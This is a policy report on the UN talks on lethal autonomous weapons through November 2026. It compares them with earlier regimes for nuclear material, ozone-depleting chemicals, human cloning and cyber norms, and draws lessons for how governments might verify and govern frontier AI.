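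In October 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called for a treaty by 2026. A month later the parties gave the expert group a mandate until 2026, but only to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They left open whether the instrument would be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the long mandate was meant to stop work from developing in the General Assembly, where military powers have no veto.

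Based on Digital Watch's list of sessions and the chair's count for the last three years, the group of experts met formally for only about 100 working days between 2017 and 2026. That is roughly five months of full-time work, although delegations also negotiated informally between sessions.

### Four votes in the General Assembly

The Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually confirms the result in December.

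| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 152 for | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Completion of the Geneva text, "with a view to future negotiations" |
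| 2026 | 163 for, 5 against | No vote by 21 November | Negotiations on an instrument |

Support stayed similar as the requests became stronger, but the opposition changed. In 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the text in committee, and China abstained, according to the UN's *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). A year later, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the text in the full Assembly, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). By October 2026, the United States and Israel had joined those three, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

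These large majorities did not move the matter out of Geneva. Officials from 96 countries attended the talks in New York in May 2025, but the resolution that followed did not require a second round. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect most countries' wish to start negotiating urgently. Many governments that wanted a treaty evidently still hoped for one that included the military powers.

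A related vote suggests how hard that may be. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Only a year earlier, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed a similar principle. The Assembly's text also referred to eliminating nuclear weapons, which may have cost it support from nuclear-armed countries.

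### The text of September 2026

From 2024 the expert group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising to show where agreement seemed possible. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate a treaty from it. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the number rose to more than 70 during one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. That same week the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

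In den Bosch was already telling Reuters that governments would miss Guterres's deadline. "We will be overtaken by technological developments," he said (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

The group's final session was due to end on 4 September. That evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report is dated 4 September, but the talks ended early the next morning.

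The delegates had at last agreed to describe an autonomous weapon by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) had already specified that a weapon can be autonomous even if a person sets the parameters of its targets. In September the chair clarified that a weapon counts as autonomous if it selects its own targets from a whole class, but may not if its users direct it at a particular formation they have already identified.

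The report also says that complying with the law requires control and human judgement, and it lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. But supporters of strict rules lost a good deal. Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on removing references to ethics, predictability, reliability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and also removed a requirement that a person check AI's preselected targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*.

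Even so, 76 states now said they were ready to negotiate, including more than half of the convention's parties (70 of 128).

### The November conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a treaty, which they wanted to finish within a year.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations got around this by meeting informally, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on coverage by Politico and NPR. Later in the week, Russia demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. It had already forced an entire annual meeting into informal session over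 observers in November 2023.

The United States and Russia both opposed a binding treaty, but the Americans seem to have been willing to let the talks continue. They proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept, while the Russians were deliberately obstructing the conference.

Accounts differ on who else resisted. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did. The Guardian leaves out Israel and adds France and Germany, but also describes European and NATO countries in general, along with China and Iran, as open to a protocol. The confusion over France and Germany probably arose because both took middle positions: France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting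 that it be a protocol.

Negotiators announced a deal at about 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The expert group will report in 2028 and may recommend making the instrument a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), but the decision does not promise one. Brazil, Ireland and other supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. The American delegation mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but it would not commit to a treaty.

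Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal to extend the talks a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which funds work on international law, called it "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

### Why it took so long

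Disagreement over definitions caused some of the earlier delay. Delegates had to describe a type of weapon that was still changing, without including every guided missile or leaving out the systems that worried them. In September 2026 the American delegate said that a shared description had "long eluded" the group. The group did agree on one, but this did not lead to negotiations two months later. Some technical questions remain, such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, but negotiators could have worked on those while drafting a treaty.

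The consensus rule better explains what happened in November. If the parties could have voted, the 70 that were ready to negotiate would have made up a simple majority. The rule also affects a text long before anyone blocks it, because each delegation can demand a deletion as a condition of its agreement. In March the Belgian delegation warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

The parties did ban blinding lasers under the same rule, but few armed forces depended on those weapons. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because several powerful armies already want them. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that these weapons could reduce harm in war and that existing law covered them, according to the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the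 High Contracting Parties*.

A more accurate weapon might kill fewer civilians, and international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how armies may fight, applies to autonomous weapons. But that law requires an attacker to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, which is hard without knowing what the weapon will strike. The ICRC therefore wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

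Military interest is probably the deeper cause of the delay, and the consensus rule allows a few objecting states to hold up everyone else. Changing the rule would have started negotiations sooner, but Russia and the United States could still have refused to join the resulting treaty.

### What the talks achieved

Defenders of the Geneva process point out that governments with very different armies now have a common text. In den Bosch called it a "monumental result". Germany's delegate said the process could have failed in many ways and that such agreements had become rare in Geneva. India, which voted against the Assembly's first resolution in 2023, asked the parties in September to endorse the agreed elements.

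Support for a treaty has also become broader and more specific. By August 2026, 130 countries favoured a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Many that had supported a treaty in principle now said they would negotiate from a particular draft. Governments could use that draft elsewhere if the Geneva talks failed.

But the delegations agree on less than the chair's description suggests. Before the report's adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and should never become the basis for a binding instrument. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. If those delegations regard the text as a summary of existing law and others as the first draft of a treaty, they have postponed their main disagreement.

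The text has also not kept pace with the weapons. When the expert meetings began in 2014, they were largely about preparing for the future. Activists cited by the Los Angeles Times say that armed drones that can strike targets by themselves have now appeared in some conflicts, although not yet on a large scale. The parties still have not agreed on restrictions designed for such drones, and could not have any before 2028.

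### Going around the objectors

There are three main ways to negotiate without everyone's agreement. The first is under Article 8 of the convention, which lets a state send the Secretary-General a written proposal for a protocol. If 65 or more parties agree, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every country. Supporters appear to have enough parties, since 70 are ready to negotiate. Panama suggested in September that governments look into this option. They would probably then argue over whether the conference needed consensus to adopt a protocol.

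The second is for a majority in the General Assembly to set up negotiations. A treaty produced this way would have the UN's authority behind it, and no state could veto the talks, though any state could still stay out.

The third option is to negotiate outside the UN, as governments did with landmines. Talks under the convention in the mid-1990s produced restrictions on mines but no complete ban. Canada then invited willing countries to write one, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa 14 months later, in December 1997. Governments used a similar approach for their 2008 ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said during the November conference that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months, RBC-Ukraine reports.

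The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Its supporters hoped an agreement among willing states would put pressure on the rest, and Stern judged in 2021 that this had largely worked. But several European countries have since withdrawn because of the threat from Russia. Even governments that once supported a ban can come to see it as a disadvantage when a dangerous neighbour has not accepted it.

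Such pressure might be weaker for autonomous weapons, because other countries would find it hard to tell who was complying with a ban. An anti-personnel mine is a distinct object, and a government can destroy its stockpile in front of inspectors. But a drone that needs a pilot's approval to fire may differ only in its software from one that doesn't.

Singapore's delegate argued in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and operating these weapons stayed out. South Africa wanted negotiations but warned against moving them to another forum, because that could deepen divisions. These are good reasons to try Geneva first, but after more than a decade of talks there, they are less persuasive as reasons to keep waiting. A treaty among willing countries would at least restrict their own armed forces, and its members could refuse to sell prohibited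 weapons to others.

A credible plan to leave the Geneva talks might also speed them up. Russia said discussing the weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. If they believed most countries were about to write a treaty without them, they would have a reason to accept negotiations they could still influence. The Assembly's majority has not yet made that threat convincing, because it has kept sending the work back to Geneva.

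### From weapons to general-purpose AI

The weapons talks show that UN negotiations can be slow when states seek rules on something that military powers want and every participant can block the result. The UN can move faster when it asks less of governments. Eleven months after the Global Digital Compact, the Assembly passed the resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can restrict anyone. Both were at work within another year.

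Some proposals on AI safety would face less resistance than limits on autonomous weapons. Generals may want a drone that chooses its own targets, but no government wants a chatbot to help terrorists make a pathogen. Sharing a warning about such a chatbot is also easier than giving up a weapon. Governments might therefore reach agreement on incident reports or testing methods much sooner than in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

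Negotiations over binding limits on frontier models would be more like the weapons talks. The United States and China both regard advanced AI as a source of military and economic power. Definitions might be even harder to agree on, because a general-purpose model can gain new abilities through an update or through tools connected to it. Any threshold for computing power would need regular revision, so negotiators could put general duties in the treaty and leave the thresholds to a technical body.

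That body would need a voting rule as well. The framework convention that Singapore proposed in September 2026 could begin as an Assembly negotiation or under a strict consensus rule like the one in Geneva. An Assembly negotiation would risk losing the countries with the leading developers, while a strict consensus rule would let either of those countries, or any other participant, hold up the rest for years. Governments would have to choose before they negotiated the contents, and a strict consensus rule would be hard to undo because any state that benefited from it could block the change.

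## What UN bodies achieved on earlier technologies

Some other UN efforts to deal with dangerous technologies went much better than the talks on autonomous weapons. Governments used UN bodies to set up nuclear inspections and to nearly end the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They also spent more than three years on a cloning treaty they never adopted, and 27 years on rules for cyberspace that some of them appear to ignore.

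| | Nuclear energy | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Human cloning | Cyber security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The United States, in 1953 | The UN's environment programme, in 1981 | France and Germany, in 2001 | Russia, in 1998 |
| How long it took | Under 4 years to an agency, 16 to a treaty in force | 6 years to an agreement on cuts | Over 3 years to a declaration | 17 years to a set of norms, 27 to a permanent forum |
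| What was binding | A ban on new nuclear-armed states, with inspections | Cuts in production and use | Nothing | Only a separate treaty on cybercrime |
| How others checked | Inspectors | National reports and measurements of the air | They didn't | No formal checks on the norms |
| What changed | Nine nuclear-armed states today, up from five in 1967 | Use down about 98 per cent by 2011 | Very little | More contact between governments, little visible restraint |

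Four cases can't prove what makes cooperation succeed, but they differ enough to suggest which conditions matter.

### Atoms for peace

On 8 December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that the leading nuclear countries give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for peaceful uses, especially electricity in countries short of power. The proposal was closer to capacity-building than to arms control. Eisenhower did not explicitly mention safeguards, the checks that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. He saw it as an advantage that governments could begin without agreeing on worldwide inspection.

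After he made the offer in public, the two governments bargained over it in private. The US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a 1956 draft, describes the notes that Washington and Moscow exchanged throughout 1954. The Americans wanted the two countries to settle the procedure between themselves and decide later whom else to invite. The Soviet government wanted to alternate meetings on the agency with meetings on a ban on using nuclear weapons. In April it raised a better objection, that reactors built for electricity also produce material for bombs.

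The Americans answered that engineers could find ways to prevent diversion. They added that they felt free to go ahead with other countries, though the Soviet Union would always be welcome. By the end of November, Moscow had stopped insisting on a pledge about weapons before any agreement on peaceful uses.

The American threat to start without Moscow may have helped, but a State Department document is poor evidence of what the Soviets were thinking. *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a historical study, suggests that Soviet leaders hoped for political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear energy worldwide.

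Twelve countries then drafted a statute and presented it to a conference at UN headquarters in October 1956. The statute came into force on 29 July 1957, according to the IAEA. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* notes that developing countries feared safeguards would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots". The Soviet Union supported India and others in opposing the safeguards. At first the agency could inspect only projects that it had assisted or that governments had asked it to check.

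### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The agency's main work came from a later treaty. Ireland had campaigned in the Assembly for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1961 the Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously. But the eighteen-country committee that negotiated the treaty resulted from an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that year, according to an official US State Department history. The two countries also chaired the committee.

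From July 1965 to April 1968, the committee spent most of its effort on the treaty, according to *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009). The decisive exchanges were between the American and Soviet co-chairs. In a declassified American memo, *Memorandum of Conversations* (1967), an official recorded on 10 August 1967 that the Soviet Union would present a joint draft if the Americans accepted two or three changes. One change would require amendments to be approved by a majority that included the nuclear powers. Two weeks later, Lyndon Johnson announced in his *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (Johnson, 1967) that the two governments were submitting the draft in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they still disagreed about it, and filled it in the following January.

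In May 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union took the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the UN General Assembly, where other countries debated it at length and obtained some changes. The treaty came into force in 1970. It allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Every other party gives up such weapons and accepts IAEA inspections of all its nuclear material.

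Many governments disliked this bargain. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that Australia's prime minister wanted to keep a nuclear option and that Brazil saw the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty. American officials also warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", the stage just short of having a bomb, under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build one. North Korea did something close to this when it announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006, although it had already been cheating for years.

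Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than many people had expected. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and three of the four newcomers since 1967 (India, Israel and Pakistan) never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty was not the only reason for the slow spread, because the United States and the Soviet Union also protected their allies and put pressure on them. But inspections made it easier for a country to give up the bomb, since it could check whether its neighbours had done the same.

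The parties have worked together less successfully since. Their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the failure to a dispute between the United States and Iran. Iran wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The treaty's duties and the inspections continue because they don't depend on these conferences.

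### What the inspectors missed

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a government declares its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check the declaration. They measure the material, compare it with the records and install seals and cameras. This works well for the places a government declares, but Iraq built its bomb programme in places it had not declared.

Iraq was a party to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they found a large secret effort to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors did not routinely visit.

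In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a stronger type of agreement, called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors may visit more places at short notice and collect dust or soil, which can contain traces of secret nuclear work. The reform took six years, and each state can still decline the protocol.

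Inspectors also depend on tips. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The IAEA investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council, because it cannot punish a country itself. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring. The United States withdrew from that deal in 2018, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Inspections gave governments good information about Iran but could not make them keep the deal.

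### The ozone layer

In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer of ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The UN's environment programme began negotiations in 1981. They led in March 1985 to the Vienna Convention, which committed states to conduct research and exchange data but required no reductions in CFCs, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

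Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs were the cause. The United States had wanted very deep cuts, while the European Community, the other large producer, had wanted much smaller ones. They agreed to halve the use of five CFCs and freeze the use of three halons, chemicals used to put out fires.

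The Montreal Protocol's design made joining attractive. Parties could not trade CFCs with countries outside the agreement, which kept companies from moving their factories to those countries, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Developing countries could increase their use of CFCs for some years before cutting it, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs of compliance. By 2021 the fund had provided $3.73 billion to 148 developing countries, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Saving the Planet by Degrees* (2021), an average of about $25 million each over three decades. Seven developed and seven developing countries oversee the spending.

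The protocol also made it easy to respond to new evidence. Panels of scientists and engineers tell the parties what is happening to the ozone layer and which replacements are ready. If the parties decide to cut a listed chemical faster, the change takes effect automatically. Only adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify. A treaty on AI could adjust a computing-power threshold in the same way, so that states would not have to ratify each new figure.

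By 2011 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had reduced their combined use of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent, and developing countries had cut theirs by more than 87 per cent, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012). The ozone layer is on course to recover by 2066, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026). This is the clearest success of the four, because scientists can measure both the chemicals and the damage.

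Monitoring under the Montreal Protocol has gaps. Scientists compared reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the protocol now covers, with the amount in the air and found a difference of 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes. They still don't know where the extra gas comes from, and large areas of the world have no monitoring stations. In an earlier case, scientists found, without inspecting factories, that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities then took action, and emissions fell.

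### Human cloning

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same genes as another person. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which researchers create a cloned embryo to obtain cells for possible treatments. The United States and Costa Rica, among others, wanted a treaty to ban both. Britain, China and India wanted each country to decide for itself about therapeutic cloning.

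The two sides agreed on part of the issue, but neither would accept a treaty limited to that part. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. A year later the committee gave up on a treaty to avoid another divisive vote, and decided to write a declaration instead.

On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a declaration calling on states to prohibit "all forms of human cloning" incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, according to the United Nations. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) reported that another 36 members were absent, so fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. Germany and France had started the process, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it.

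Britain's representative called the UN declaration on human cloning weak and said it would not affect his country's support for stem cell research. South Korea and Japan also said it would not change their policies. Singapore's delegate complained that other countries had "hijacked" an initiative that began with unanimous support for banning reproductive cloning. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human since, but the declaration probably has little to do with that, because many countries had their own bans and few people had a strong reason to try.

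A resolution on AI-assisted bioweapons could fail in a similar way if its sponsors also used it to settle disputes about technology transfer or export controls. In November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). The text endorsed human rights, which most Western governments support, but also called for wider sharing of technology and warned against a few companies and states monopolising AI. The Assembly had adopted the American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 without a vote. A treaty limited to one widely feared danger would have a better chance of succeeding than one that also covered its sponsors' other complaints.

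### The eleven cyber norms

Russia put information security on the UN General Assembly's agenda in 1998. Six groups of governmental experts have studied it since 2004, and four reached consensus, according to *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026).

The most important result was a list of eleven voluntary norms in 2015. For example, states should not attack critical infrastructure that civilians depend on or the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks, and they should not knowingly let others use their territory for such attacks. American, Chinese and Russian experts accepted the list, and the Assembly endorsed it that December. The same month, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

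The next group failed in 2017 because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations, including the right to self-defence. The Assembly then created two competing groups, one proposed by Russia and open to all states, the other a group of experts backed by the United States. Both reached consensus in 2021. A second open group, chaired by the Singaporean ambassador Burhan Gafoor, held eleven sessions and finished in July 2025.

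Gafoor's group produced a directory, in use since May 2024, of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. It is similar to the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced, but is open to every UN member. The UN tests the directory by sending messages to the contacts. Governments have given very mixed feedback on its use, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, and they have not agreed on a standard form for messages.

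The group also agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in July 2026. The old disputes have continued there. According to Kommersant, Russia wants new binding rules, while the United States and most Western countries want to keep the rules voluntary. A single state can exclude an outside organisation. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) report in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that states blocked 50 of the 92 that applied, and that Russia objected to 43 of those 50. Many of the blocked organisations run networks or respond to attacks, so the forum has lost people who could tell diplomats whether a rule would work.

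### Whether states obey the norms

Paul Meyer, a former Canadian diplomat, writes in *Global Cyber Security* (Meyer, 2026) that states have frequently broken the norms. His main example is the apparently widespread practice of hiding malicious software in an adversary's power grids, transport controls and water systems. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* goes further, arguing that state behaviour "has not meaningfully changed". It cites the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, whose operators have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020, sometimes under the protection of local authorities.

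The fraud compounds are good evidence because everyone knows where they are. The evidence about governments' own hacking is weaker because governments conceal these operations, and nobody can count the attacks that officials considered and rejected. Both critics are also arguing for stronger accountability. But if the norms had much effect, one would expect to find some cases of a government stopping an operation because of them, and neither critic offers one.

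Meyer supports a peer review system in which governments would regularly examine how well each of them follows the norms. This could make governments explain what they do about criminals on their own territory, which is easier for others to see than secret operations. It would not expose the secret operations themselves.

The Assembly also adopted a binding treaty on cybercrime in December 2024, five years after voting to start work on it. The treaty requires parties to outlaw offences such as breaking into computers, and to help one another collect electronic evidence. Governments could agree on it more easily because it mainly deals with criminals, not with what their own intelligence services do. But a government that protects criminals can still refuse to cooperate.

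States adopted the UN Cybercrime Convention without settling its purpose. In January 2026, they could not agree on rules for the meetings of its parties. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China has since proposed adding an offence of intentionally spreading false information with AI, and that Russia has proposed a much longer list that includes extremism and the criminal use of AI. A treaty on the misuse of AI could face similar disagreements, since some governments would use it against terrorists and others against critics.

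### Agreement among the leading powers

The nuclear case is the only one in which the leading powers agreed before most other countries did. On ozone, the largest producers reached their compromise inside the UN negotiations. On cloning, the leading powers agreed on the narrow ban but not on the scope of the treaty. Agreement between powerful countries isn't enough, because they accepted the cyber norms in 2015 and had little reason to fear that anyone would enforce them.

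What the powers had to give up also matters. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricted other countries, which benefited both the United States and the Soviet Union. An agreement to keep dangerous AI from terrorists would be similar, and Washington and Beijing might well support it. Limits on frontier models would fall mostly on American and Chinese developers, so a better comparison for them is the treaties in which Washington and Moscow cut their own nuclear arsenals and inspected each other's. Those treaties worked for many years without a UN inspector. Russia then stopped allowing inspections and suspended its participation in the last of them in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, as Wasil and colleagues describe.

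The United States and China have so far agreed to talk, to warn each other of incidents and, in general terms, to keep humans in control. This is closer to the notes that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged on nuclear energy in 1954 than to their joint draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967.

### Violations that others can measure

Ozone-depleting chemicals end up in air that anyone can sample. Nuclear material is harder to check, but enriching uranium takes large facilities and can leave traces that inspectors recognise. Malicious software may stay hidden for years, and the victim may never be able to prove who put it there.

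AI has something in common with each of these earlier technologies. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues describe computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". The EU's AI Act already applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and an order by Joe Biden, since revoked, required developers to report training above 10²⁶. Inspectors with access to a data centre could therefore check compliance with a limit on training in much the same way as they check a uranium plant.

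They would have more trouble checking whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and her colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer difficult biology questions and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests a trial in which non-experts attempt the task with and without the model's help, which would be much more convincing but slow and expensive.

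Copies of a trained AI model are as hard to track as copies of any other software. Inspecting only declared sites, the weakness exposed in Iraq, would be a bigger problem for AI because inspectors would miss a copy running in an undeclared data centre. An agreement on AI would be easiest to verify if it covered the training of very large models, and much harder if it covered how people use them.

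### Substitutes

Companies could give up CFCs because they could sell other chemicals that did the same job. The rules also helped to create those substitutes. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation gave it a market. The phase-out has been much slower where no good substitute exists. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires, decades after governments agreed to end its production.

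No country has found a substitute for nuclear weapons, although a promise of protection from a nuclear-armed ally has served some of the same purpose. Intelligence agencies have no obvious substitute for hacking. Supporters of therapeutic cloning research thought it might lead to treatments that nothing else could provide.

For frontier AI, the closest equivalent would be a model that is just as useful and much safer. For some dangers this is possible. A developer could remove detailed knowledge of pathogens from a model with little loss to most users, or offer the model through its own servers instead of letting people download it. But the ability to find software flaws is both valuable and dangerous, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. The US and Chinese governments also want AI to give them a lead over each other, and no safer product would replace that lead. Substitutes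 could therefore support rules about particular features of a model, but they are unlikely to persuade either government to accept a limit on overall ability.

### Money and trade

Paying countries to comply worked for ozone because the fund could pay for specific things with a clear price, such as new factory equipment. The IAEA similarly helped its members use nuclear technology in medicine and energy. The cyber talks offered much less. Governments postponed a proposed voluntary fund, and Digital Watch reports that the lack of firm support frustrated developing countries.

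For AI, funding could pay for incident response teams, testing staff and computing power in countries that lack them. Most UN members want this support more than they want safety rules, so an agreement that included both could attract many of them. The funding would not persuade the United States or China, which can already afford these things.

Trade restrictions might persuade reluctant countries to join an AI agreement. The Montreal Protocol put pressure on countries to join because its members traded the controlled chemicals only among themselves. Governments could apply similar pressure by admitting only AI models that had passed a common test. But in 1987 the largest producers were inside the agreement and used the trade rule against small outsiders. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI agreement, its members would be trying to shut out the two main suppliers, and would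 probably suffer more than the suppliers did.

### Why both sides cite the nuclear case

Work on nuclear controls moved back and forth between the UN and the governments in Washington and Moscow for fifteen years, so the history supports both people who want to begin AI cooperation at the UN and people who want to begin with Washington and Beijing. Eisenhower made his proposal to the General Assembly, Ireland won the Assembly's support for a non-proliferation treaty before the superpowers had drafted one, and an international agency carries out the inspections. But Washington and Moscow settled the main points privately both times, and they created the committee that negotiated the treaty.

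The private talks between the superpowers were essential. A General Assembly majority could not have made the Soviet Union help found an agency, or written a treaty that both superpowers would enforce among their allies. The IAEA's history therefore does not show that the UN can regulate a powerful technology without the leading countries' consent.

But the two governments also needed an inspectorate that other countries would accept, and they could not create one between themselves. The treaty asked more than a hundred other countries to give up nuclear weapons, and those countries had little reason to let American or Soviet officials inspect them. The IAEA had existed for more than ten years by then. It was weak, and many of its members distrusted safeguards, but it had inspectors and some practice in using them. When the two governments agreed on a treaty, they could give the job of inspection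 to an organisation that other countries had already joined.

The IAEA's link with the UN came partly from Soviet bargaining. In 1954 the Soviet Union objected to an American plan for an agency that would not be responsible to the General Assembly or the Security Council. The IAEA was eventually made to report to both, which gave its board a way to take Iran's violations to the Security Council half a century later.

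This history gives governments a reason to build technical skills at the UN before the United States and China agree on limits, as long as they don't expect those skills to produce the agreement. It also gives the two governments a reason to involve the UN early if they want other countries to accept their rules. The timing may be the hardest part to copy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect just over 16 years after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the IAEA approved stronger inspections 27 years after that.

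## Whether a UN panel can tell governments what is dangerous

Before governments can agree on limits for frontier models, they need to know which abilities are dangerous and how good the evidence is. A few can test models themselves, but the rest have to rely on someone else's judgement. The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel to provide an assessment that every country could use. The Panel's first report, published on 1 July 2026, is a useful summary for governments without their own experts, but the Panel can't see information that AI companies keep private.

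### Choosing the forty members

The UN invited applications in the autumn of 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel. Guterres based his list of 40 on expertise, region, gender and nominations from governments. The Panel's 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, while Iran, Israel and Russia have one each.

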